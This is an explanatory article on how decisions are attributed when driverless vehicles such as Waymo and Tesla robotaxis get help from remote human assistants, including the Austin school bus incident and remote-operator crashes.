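# Who Decided? Attributing Decisions in Systems That Mix Autonomy with Remote Human Assistance

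## What is remote human assistance, and why does it blur who decided?

Remote human assistance is help that a person at a distance gives to a machine that otherwise works alone. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for self-driving vehicles, gives the example of a driverless car that stops because its software classifies an object in its lane as too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and instructs the car to go on, and the car drives over it.

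It is hard to say who decided that the car should move again. Software stopped the car and set it moving again, but the remote assistant supplied the one fact that made moving sensible. A company had decided beforehand which objects the car should stop for, what the assistant would see and how much weight to give the answer. If the bag had held a brick, any of them might have contributed to the mistake.

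### Driving, assisting and watching

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. It performs the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road from moment to moment, but not choosing the destination. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle information, advice or approval while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, which many people call teleoperation, the distant person performs the driving task. Remote monitoring is a third category, which the British standards body BSI (2023) defines as continual oversight of a vehicle from beyond line of sight.

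Under these definitions, a person can do some of the thinking in driving without counting as a driver. SAE International's breakdown of the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects, which is what the assistant did with the bag. It also includes planning manoeuvres, and in a companion example a remote person gives the car a new path around unannounced roadworks. SAE International counts both as assistance because the ADS still performs the complete task, with help. The driver and the assistant seem to differ in timing and authority, a distinction engineers can work with. A remote driver acts in real time and can overrule the ADS on steering and speed, whereas an assistant responds to a particular event and leaves the car's motion to the software.

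Legal definitions have a different emphasis. The Law Commission (2023), which reviews the law of England and Wales, found little agreement on what a remote driver is. Its own definition covers anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates, and anyone who watches the vehicle or the road so they can step in at once for safety. Under that definition, someone who never touches a control could be driving. In April 2023, BSI adopted the idea in place of wording adapted from SAE International. European Union law starts from a prohibition. A 2022 regulation, quoted by the French transport directorate, DGITM (2024), provides that the "remote intervention operator" "shall not drive".

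Global rules have not settled the matter. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal to one of the forum's working groups, reports that a 2026 text of the rules refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination.

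When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it seeks a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. SAE International allows that state to be a halt in the car's current path. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard, so that merely pausing in live traffic would not qualify. He wrote after a power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo robotaxis stood still in junctions and traffic lanes. Waymo explained that its cars treat dead signals as four-way stops and had passed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, but that they sometimes ask a person for a confirmation check, and a surge of these requests created a backlog. If that account is right, nobody chose to block the streets, and the jams arose partly because many cars were each waiting for an answer.

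### Who the distant person is

The remote human in a robotaxi service is a worker at a screen. Waymo's agents see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car perceives, according to the company's *Fleet response* (2024). They can indicate that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and that they respond to requests without continuously watching any car. Half work in Arizona or Michigan, and a US team of the most experienced agents handles collisions, towing and dealings with the police, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Tesla, by contrast, told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff can take control of a car and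 drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

In content moderation, the remote human is a reviewer, often employed by an outsourcing firm. Software scans posts on a social network, acts on some by itself and sends others to a queue. The reviewer compares each queued post with the platform's written policy and can typically leave it up, remove it or pass it to someone more senior. The reviewer does not usually write the policy and never sees the posts that the software left out of the queue. Some reviewers have so little time or context that they provide only nominal review, meaning a sign-off that is too quick, too poorly informed or too constrained to change the outcome.

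AI agents make decisions harder to attribute because the human who assists is often the customer. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out tasks with several steps. Before it spends money, deletes files or sends a message, it may pause and ask for approval, and the user can agree, refuse or change the instruction. The user who approves the action also set the goal. Some products have also used workers for the vendor, who correct the agent or do part of the task out of the customer's sight.

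### Five steps inside one decision

It is easier to say who decided if we split the decision into steps. Somebody or something has to notice a problem, frame the question, answer it or propose an action, authorise that action, and execute it. The table breaks three simple cases into these steps. The moderation and agent cases are illustrations, and real systems also divide the work in other ways.

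| Step | Car and empty bag | Doubtful post | Agent buying a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | ADS detects an object and stops | Software flags the post, or a user reports it | Agent reaches a payment page |
| Framing the question | ADS sends a request with camera views | Queue presents the post under one policy heading | Agent summarises the purchase |
| Answering or proposing | Assistant identifies the bag | Reviewer judges that the post breaks the policy | Agent proposes a fare |
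| Authorising | Assistant instructs the car to proceed; the ADS may still refuse | Reviewer's verdict, or a rule that acts on it | User approves |
| Executing | ADS drives on | Software removes the post | Agent pays |

A car's failure to notice that it needs help is easy to overlook, because it leaves no exchange with a remote person to examine. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and frequent critic of the industry, argues that many robotaxi incidents occur because the car did not detect that it needed to ask for help. The company is still involved in these incidents, even though no remote person is, because its engineers chose the conditions that trigger a request. Koopman adds that pressure to limit requests works against safety.

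The way a car words its question can determine much of the answer. In Waymo's own example, a car meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones and asks an agent which lane the cones are meant to close. The question presumes that they close one. Similarly, any drawing the agent sees of what the car perceives will leave out whatever the car missed, and the agent has to spot the omission on the camera feeds.

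Answers also differ in how much they leave to the software. An assistant who tells a car that a lane is closed leaves it to work out a route, while one who proposes a path does much of that work. The system's arbitration rule then determines whether it accepts, rejects or overrides the human input, or acts before the input arrives. *In use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation*, from the British transport research firm TRL, allows for three arrangements: the operator has full authority over the vehicle's actions, the vehicle keeps the final say, or the design splits authority between them. Waymo gives the final say to its ADS. Smith speculates that during the San Francisco power cut the assistants may have been able to reach the cars, but the cars rejected every recommendation. Such a veto could produce an outcome that no person wanted.

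Witnesses see only the execution of a decision, which is a poor guide to the other steps. In a San Francisco case, according to Koopman, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction. Waymo appears to describe the same event in a crash report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), though the match is inferred from the details and Koopman gives no date. The car was standing at a junction and began to move while facing a red light. It detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. The report lists the ADS as engaged and the driver or operator type as "None", and its public narrative does not mention a remote person.

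Both accounts can be accurate, because Waymo's report covers execution and Koopman's covers the answer. Neither reveals how the ADS read the light from the car's cameras, or why it accepted the assistant's answer if it had evidence against it. Those facts belong to the authorising step. Without them, nobody can tell whether the ADS couldn't read the signal and relied on a wrong answer, or read the signal correctly and accepted the wrong answer anyway.

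### What happened, and who must answer for it

Attribution means finding out which person, machine or organisation made or shaped a given decision. It is a question of fact, and it comes before questions of accountability, moral blame and legal liability, which people often raise at the same time. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Moral blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and it depends on what that person knew and could have done. Legal liability is whatever the law attaches to the event, such as a fine or a duty to pay damages.

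The answers can point to different parties. Suppose the assistant in San Francisco did give the wrong colour, but the video was blurred and the company expected a reply within seconds. We would still attribute the wrong answer to the assistant, though much of the blame might belong to whoever designed the job. The legal consequences may fall on the company. Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, reported that new California rules let police cite the company for a moving violation even with no human driver in the vehicle. An officer who sees a car run a red light can act on that rule without knowing whether anyone told it "green". The company can therefore be held accountable before anyone works out who decided, but fixing the problem requires knowing, because retraining an assistant does nothing for a car whose software ignores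 its own cameras. In some cases nobody fairly meets the conditions for being responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Job titles do not show who made a decision either. SAE International assigns roles by what the design expects of each party, not by what that party does. A driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The role therefore helps show who should have acted, but not who did. SAE International also warns that "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings that differ from its own.

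Koopman would resolve this by treating anyone whose input to a robotaxi proximately causes a mishap as, in some sense, a driver. The proposal rightly takes the assistant's influence seriously, but the definition is too broad, since it would also include a police officer who waves a car into danger. It also conflates attribution with blame, although Koopman himself cautions against blaming every crash on "semi-disposable" remote workers.

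### Why accounts of the same event differ

In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee about the company's remote staff, some of them in the Philippines. Audacy's *Waymo confirms overseas remote drivers* presented this as an acknowledgement that the cars can hand control to remote human drivers. The same month, Waymo wrote that its assistants give advice that the ADS can use or reject. Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that these people are drivers "in a very real sense" but not full teleoperators. The newsletter Changing Lanes agreed with Waymo, comparing the ADS to a quiz contestant who phones a friend but remains responsible for the answer.

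Each side benefits from its wording. Waymo sells autonomy, and calling the assistants' input "advice" protects that claim. It also keeps the assistants outside the rules that apply to drivers, which matters because half of them work overseas and need only a local driving licence. But if the software is "in control of the vehicle at all times", as Waymo has put it, then a bad manoeuvre is the software's failure even when a person suggested it. After a crash, a company may prefer to call it "human error".

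Calling remote assistants "drivers" strengthens critics' case for licensing, disclosure and limits on overseas staffing. It also exposes the workers to blame, because people blame drivers for crashes. Markey's office concedes that remote staff generally do not steer or brake, but argues that frequent help would still undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The office's report also cites a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. It concludes that assistants have significant power over the cars and that the software failed to reject unsafe guidance. These conclusions are compatible, because the assistant supplied the answer and the software authorised the car to act on it.

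Much of the disagreement is about whether "control" means only steering the car or also determining where it goes. An industry best practice from AVSC (2023), a consortium of automated-vehicle companies, describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". That description is accurate for steering, but it doesn't specify how much the guidance determines where the car goes. Counting how often an automated driving system (ADS) rejects the advice it receives, and how often it is right to do so, would provide better evidence of this than the terms either side uses.

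## What happens, step by step, when a driverless car asks a person for help?

A request for help passes through eight steps. Something triggers it, the ADS sends a prompt, software assigns the prompt to an agent, and the agent looks at the scene and answers. The ADS then checks the answer and acts on it, and the request closes. At Waymo, the agent's part typically takes seconds.

AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, described a typical case in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead traffic onto the shoulder, where the car does not normally drive. The ADS sends its sensor data to a remote assistant, who replies that using the shoulder is acceptable. The car then follows the lines around the construction.

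Much of what is public about company procedures comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. The companies were May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. All of them had an interest in making the human role look small, and none included test results for its safeguards. The letters are therefore better evidence of what remote staff are allowed to do than of how well the safeguards work.

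### From trigger to answer

Engineers mostly decide what triggers a request for help. AVSC defines a trigger as an event or condition that prompts the vehicle to seek support, and developers set the thresholds in advance, according to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), which summarises AVSC's document. The worst failure, which Koopman stresses, is that a car in trouble never sends a request. Companies also differ in how much trouble a car must be in before a person gets involved. Motional's agents step in when a car has stopped and does not move on, according to Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023). Waymo's letter says its cars sometimes send requests as a precaution, even when the ADS could confidently proceed. At Tesla, riders can request help too. A request is therefore weak evidence that a car was stuck.

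The company's designers also shape the prompt, and bad wording can make even a short answer hard to interpret. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The prompt combines two questions, so the answer could mean that the agent mistook the bus for another vehicle, or that they recognised it but missed the lights. The prompt also didn't ask directly whether the car should stay stopped.

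Software usually decides who gets the request. Waymo's system matches it with a free agent who is certified for that type of task, and Tesla's staff can connect to a car only when internal software assigns them. This process is most vulnerable when too many requests arrive at once. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests surged at about 5 pm on 20 December 2025, during the San Francisco power cut. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

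Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This moves part of the judgement from agents, who dealt with one junction at a time, to whoever or whatever marks the region. A wrong mark could affect many cars at once.

The agent then has to understand the scene. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the ADS does, and can see what it intends to do next. Motional's see only the exterior views. Koopman points out that a remote person lacks directional sound and the feel of the road, and may have poor video at night. He suggests that someone joining might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene. Agents have real discretion at this step, but companies expect them to work faster than that. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time an agent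 takes to connect and resolve a request.

Answers range widely in importance. At Waymo, the simplest tasks are checking whether a car is occupied or clean, and the most complex involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. Some answers lift a restriction on the software. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest choices that may take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and AVSC's list of assistance functions includes temporarily modifying a driving policy. In Foldenauer's shoulder example, the assistant supplies a fact about the road markings and also permits the car to do something it otherwise would not.

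### The check, the manoeuvre and the close

Discretion then returns to the ADS. All seven companies told Markey that their systems can decline unsafe guidance. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. Motional's cars check again before moving, because a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb while the agent was drawing a path. They also refuse any path over a kerb.

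These examples all involve paths, which are the easiest kind of advice to check. If a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist whatever the agent thinks. An answer about the colour of a light or the status of a school bus is harder to check, since the ADS may have sent the request because its own reading was uncertain. It could still refuse an answer that conflicts with the evidence it has. But the claim that the ADS can reject advice is more convincing for paths than for answers of this kind, such as the wrong one the Austin car accepted.

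During the manoeuvre the ADS controls the steering, speed and timing, except when Tesla's staff take over. The main risks are that the scene changes or the connection fails. Motional's cars are designed to come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection during a request. Aurora says a truck that gets no reply would do something safe on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

A request can end in several ways. If a Waymo car proceeds on the advice, the agent returns to the pool to await another request. In its letter, Waymo mentions no duty to watch the manoeuvre to its end. If the advice does not work, the company may send someone to collect the car. Sometimes an outsider moves it first, as in the Austin incident that Axios covered, when a police officer got in and drove the Waymo car out of the way. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk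 condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone, so whether a person takes part depends on the vehicle's design.

### How much authority each company gives its staff

The table compares the seven designs as the companies described them in early 2026. The delay figures cover one-way transmission and exclude the time a person takes to answer. Markey's office collected most of these figures in follow-up correspondence.

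| Company | What remote staff may do | Limit on their authority | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck sends a trigger | Cannot drive the truck | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposal or suggest another choice | No access to the controls | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Cannot steer, brake or accelerate | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
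| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | ADS is designed to override risky input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, or drive it as a last resort | Takeover at 2 mph or less; top speed 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, propose lanes and paths | No remote driving; a 2 mph shoulder tool exists | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Cannot drive the car | Worst case 333 ms |

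Companies differ in who produces the plan, which matters for attribution. Motional's car stops and sends its agent a proposal, which the agent may approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. If the agent approves a bad plan, the software proposed it and the person authorised it. These roles are reversed when a Zoox or Waymo agent suggests a bad path and the car takes it. The likely mistakes also differ, because an agent who mostly sees plausible plans may approve them too readily, while one who draws a path has to notice every hazard along it.

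Tesla's design gives remote staff the most control. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it directly if the ADS grants access. Tesla says this can free a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or company employee. One passage of its letter allows takeover at 2 mph or less, but another allows direct input only from a standstill. Staff have driven cars this way on public roads, and by July 2026 Tesla had reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to Electrek (2026). Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in which the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.

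Besides Tesla, the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use teleoperation, according to Changing Lanes. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that developers should choose between the two methods by asking which situations the ADS cannot handle alone within the conditions it is designed for. That seems a sensible starting point, because advice is of little use to a car that cannot act on it. Sending a person to the car instead takes longer but avoids driving it over a mobile network.

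### Where advice ends and driving begins

Under AVSC's 2023 definitions, remote assistance concerns tactical functions, which happen over seconds, such as choosing a lane or overtaking. Remote driving, which may cover only part of the driving task, includes operational functions, which happen over milliseconds, such as steering to stay in a lane or braking for a sudden hazard. AVSC follows J3016 here, and a proposal for UN guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses similar wording.

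The distinction is useful in engineering because a delay that ruins steering may not harm a choice of lane. But it still allows an assistant a great deal of influence. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, even when a remote person's instruction prevails over the system's own action, that person has not taken over the driving task, because the ADS still performs it.

Waymo's shoulder tool is a hard case for the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. If a car stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the US could prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it was out of the lane. In a February 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo said that nobody had ever used the tool outside training and that no human can start driving one of its cars remotely.

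Waymo has not given enough detail to show whether the tool contradicts that statement. If the agent starts a manoeuvre that the ADS plans and can abort, the prompt resembles other advice. If the agent chooses the angle and the ADS just carries out the instruction, a person is steering and accelerating, however slowly. That would probably count as remote driving under the British definition, which covers anyone who performs any one of those actions. One way to test this would be to place an obstacle beside the car and check whether the ADS still carries out the prompt.

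### Koopman's argument and the six roles

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that the debate about drivers and assistants should instead focus on whether the remote person's decision can harm someone, whether or not that person has a steering wheel. His examples include interpreting a traffic officer's gestures, deciding whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, and judging whether a car can safely move after a crash. A mistake in any of these could injure someone even if the software then drives perfectly.

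Koopman explains the reasoning in more detail in a later essay, *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, part of a collaboration with the journalist Junko Yoshida. He argues that a system confident enough to act would not need a person's opinion, and that asking for one is a waste of time if a different answer would change nothing. He concludes that the answer must affect what the vehicle does, and that the person who gives it has a duty to take reasonable care.

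The essay proposes six roles in place of the two categories. Each role has an on-site and a remote version, and one person may move between several roles in a shift. The table lists the remote versions.

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's operation | Steering a car from a remote desk |
| Supervisor | Watches continuously and intervenes even if the car sends no request | Watching a car with an emergency stop button to hand |
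| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan at the system's request | Judging whether a light is red or green |
| Responder | Works out what to do when the system cannot cope | Finding a way out for a stuck car |
| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take up another role | Waiting in a pool for a request |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit for use | Deciding whether a car with a fault should end its trip |

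The roles are more informative than "assistant" because they specify who has to notice a problem. A supervisor must spot it unprompted, while a decider can rely on the system to send a request. The system asks a decider for an opinion on a particular plan, but asks a responder the more open question of what to do now.

One Waymo employee can hold several of these roles within minutes. After one of the company's cars struck a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB. That is a responder's work, and the student's safety could have depended on it. The role of Zoox's staff is ambiguous, because they monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. They are supervisors if they have to act on a danger they happen to see, and on standby if they don't.

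The industry replies that the vehicle remains responsible for driving safely. Aurora, citing AVSC, told Markey that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task, and that the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Waymo adds that requests are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time. In the AutoVision News article, Koopman himself called AVSC's document "useful and timely" and said it made clear that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. By 2026, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants*, he strongly disagreed with any notion that assistants have no role in safety.

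The industry's reply shows that an assistant does not carry a driver's continuous burden, but it leaves open whether the assistant's answers affect safety, because a document can assign responsibility to the vehicle without changing what caused it to move. Koopman's argument also has a gap, because a car's request for help does not prove that the answer affected its movement. For example, Waymo's cars alert an agent to confirm a suspected collision, but they are designed to pull over with or without the confirmation, which may still be useful for getting help to the scene. Where the answer did affect the car's movement, Koopman's conclusion seems right.

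The way the companies manage their staff gives him some support. Yoshida notes in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* that companies that say these workers have no safety role also emphasize how carefully they select and monitor them. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. In August 2026, AVSC (2026) published a further best practice on training remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance. Drug tests and checks of driving records suggest that companies worry about unsafe answers as well as about keeping trips running smoothly.

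### Late answers and requests that lapse

Delay also complicates attribution, because an agent can correctly describe the picture on the screen after the road has changed. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. It criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, where the median one-way delay is 100 milliseconds longer than for agents in the US.

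The time an agent takes to review the request and reply probably matters more than the transmission delay. Waymo's figures cover only transmission, while the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". A car crossing the junction at 25 mph travels a little over 2 metres in the 200 milliseconds that a round trip to an overseas agent adds, and more than 33 metres in three seconds. Moving every agent to the US would therefore remove only a small part of the delay, although long interruptions to the connection could still matter wherever the agents are.

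The companies rely on the ADS to deal with answers that arrive too late. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Zoox says its cars would not act on stale guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a risk. May Mobility's safeguard depends on how soon a command expires, and Zoox's depends on the car detecting the conflict. The sensors have a good chance of detecting a child who steps into a crossing after an agent has correctly reported it empty. But if a police officer has waved traffic to a stop since the agent's report, the car may have to interpret the kind of gesture that made it request help.

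Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies, since it keeps gathering information while it waits. If so, counting requests would greatly overstate how often people influence the cars. But the claim doesn't cover the remaining requests, which may well be the hardest. Some answers to those requests change what the car does, some confirm what it would have done anyway, and the ADS rejects others. An observer in the street could not tell whether an answer changed what the car did or only confirmed it, because the car drives on in both cases.

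Waymo has made much the same point to California's regulator, which counts stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The company wrote that without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed remote assistance to continue. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to any claim that the assistance was unnecessary.

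Sometimes the car waits for an answer. In the same filing, Waymo explained that when a car requests confirmation at a dark traffic signal, it waits until an agent has dealt with the request. The ADS still controls the vehicle in the sense that it is holding the brakes, but whether the car enters the junction depends on a person who may not yet have seen the request.

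## What do crashes and traffic violations show about who acted?

Public accounts of robotaxi incidents usually show what the car did and sometimes what a remote person told it to do, but they rarely show why the software accepted the advice or what it would have done without it. The fullest account so far is of an incident in which a remote agent in Michigan sent a one-word message to a car in Texas.

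### Austin, 12 January 2026

The NTSB reconstructed this incident partly from video, and the school bus involved carried cameras that record drivers who ignore its stop arms. At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, the bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, which has no central divider. Its red lights were strobing and its two stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way, and Texas law required it to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB describes these events:

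1. The Waymo car stops for the bus, before any other vehicle does.
2. Three cars heading in the same direction as the bus overtake it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car sends remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car, heading in the Waymo car's direction, passes the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replies "No".
6. The Waymo car sets off and passes the bus while the stop arms are still out.
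7. The car behind the Waymo does the same.

The NTSB gives no clock times for the separate steps, so the prompt may have gone out before or after the three cars overtook. But the ADS clearly detected the bus and stopped without help. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and only the Waymo car had requested remote assistance first.

The account does not cover what the agent saw, how long they took to reply or what the ADS had concluded about the lights by itself. The three overtaking cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the bus from the cameras. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. Both are guesses, which the images on the agent's screen would help to test.

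Some news coverage claimed more than the investigators had. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) appeared two days after the preliminary report, in which the NTSB said it was still determining the probable cause. The agent's answer was certainly a human error, but whether it led to the violation also depends on how the ADS used it, and establishing that takes causal analysis. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car to send its question, but the NTSB doesn't say why the car sent it. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) placed the car behind the bus, where an agent would have had a quite different view of the lights and stop arms.

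In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimated that the NTSB's final report would take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. Meanwhile, the investigation has grown. The preliminary report mentions another Austin incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also reviewing cases in which vehicles drove past lowered railway crossing arms and the wrong way on a university campus.

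### The violations before and after

By January 2026, Waymo cars had been illegally passing school buses for months. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traces the violations to a software feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. After that, the ADS could wrongly classify a car stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way.

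No remote person appears in this explanation. The ADS noticed the bus, misjudged the situation and acted on that judgement. Yet a bystander would have seen much the same thing as in the January incident: a car that slowed or stopped for a bus and then passed it with the stop arms still out. The two failures need different remedies, because a software patch that corrects the ADS's misjudgement would not stop a remote agent from misreading a picture.

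| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August software release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across its fleet |
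| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after an agent's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

The available counts cannot be matched closely enough to sort the incidents by cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. The district told NHTSA that five more occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo installed the fix over 12 days, so a car that passed a bus in the first half of November might have had either version. The Austin total had reached about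 two dozen by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six other incidents.

The NTSB's preliminary report describes a remote answer in only one of these incidents, the one on 12 January, but the others may have involved one too. Five weeks before that incident, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to state the criteria by which the ADS or remote assistance decides that a car may go forward despite a stopped school bus. For each incident, NHTSA wanted the time of any request for help from a driverless car and all video of any remote involvement. It also asked how Waymo designs and changes the interface its agents use, which is relevant to the badly worded prompt in Austin.

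If Waymo responded in full to the letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA can count the remote answers in the incidents up to that date. The incidents after that date are now more puzzling. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. In the recall query, NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

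The later violations have at least three possible explanations. The fix may have failed to remove the defect, the software may have had some other fault around school buses, or agents may have given more wrong answers. An agent gave a wrong answer in the January incident, but no public evidence supports blaming agents for most of the later violations. It would be equally premature to assume that the software acted alone in all the others.

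Some evidence favors Waymo, which says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also points out that the total number of incidents is hidden. However, the citation-free period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody catches the violation. Waymo's Mauricio Peña has said the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, whereas Koopman roughly estimated that they break the rules perhaps ten times as often. Neither comparison separates the software's mistakes from the agents'.

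### Tesla's remote operators

Tesla's remote staff have crashed cars while driving them. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi failed to move forward, and the safety monitor, an employee riding in the car, asked for support. A teleoperator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

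The January 2026 crash began in a similar way. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of the entry in NHTSA's crash data, includes Tesla's narrative. The safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. A teleoperator took over while the car was stationary, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front-left fender and tyre.

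The final manoeuvre in these two crashes is fairly easy to attribute, because a teleoperator was driving when the car hit something. But other parties contributed to the situation. The ADS had got stuck or needed help finding its way, the safety monitor had called for support, and Tesla had chosen the cameras, the connection and the controls. In WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, says the crashes raise questions about what the teleoperator can see and how much delay there is. If the barricade was outside the camera view, for example, retraining the operator would not prevent another crash. In its narrative of the January crash, Tesla also says the safety monitor was in the car, but not whether they could have braked or tried to.

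It is unclear whether a person or the ADS was steering in the Houston crash of May 2026. A car with no passenger had stopped on a dead-end road. According to Tesla's account, given in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the car entered a grassy slope "while the ADS was being supported remotely", then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the "remote assistance operator" continued to recover it. Electrek takes this to mean that a person was driving. That may well be right, since Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely and the account attributes the contact with the stump to the operator. But the same words could describe someone who nudged the car or changed its path while the ADS did the steering.

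All three crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit probably kept the damage small, but it doesn't ensure that an operator can see a fence in time.

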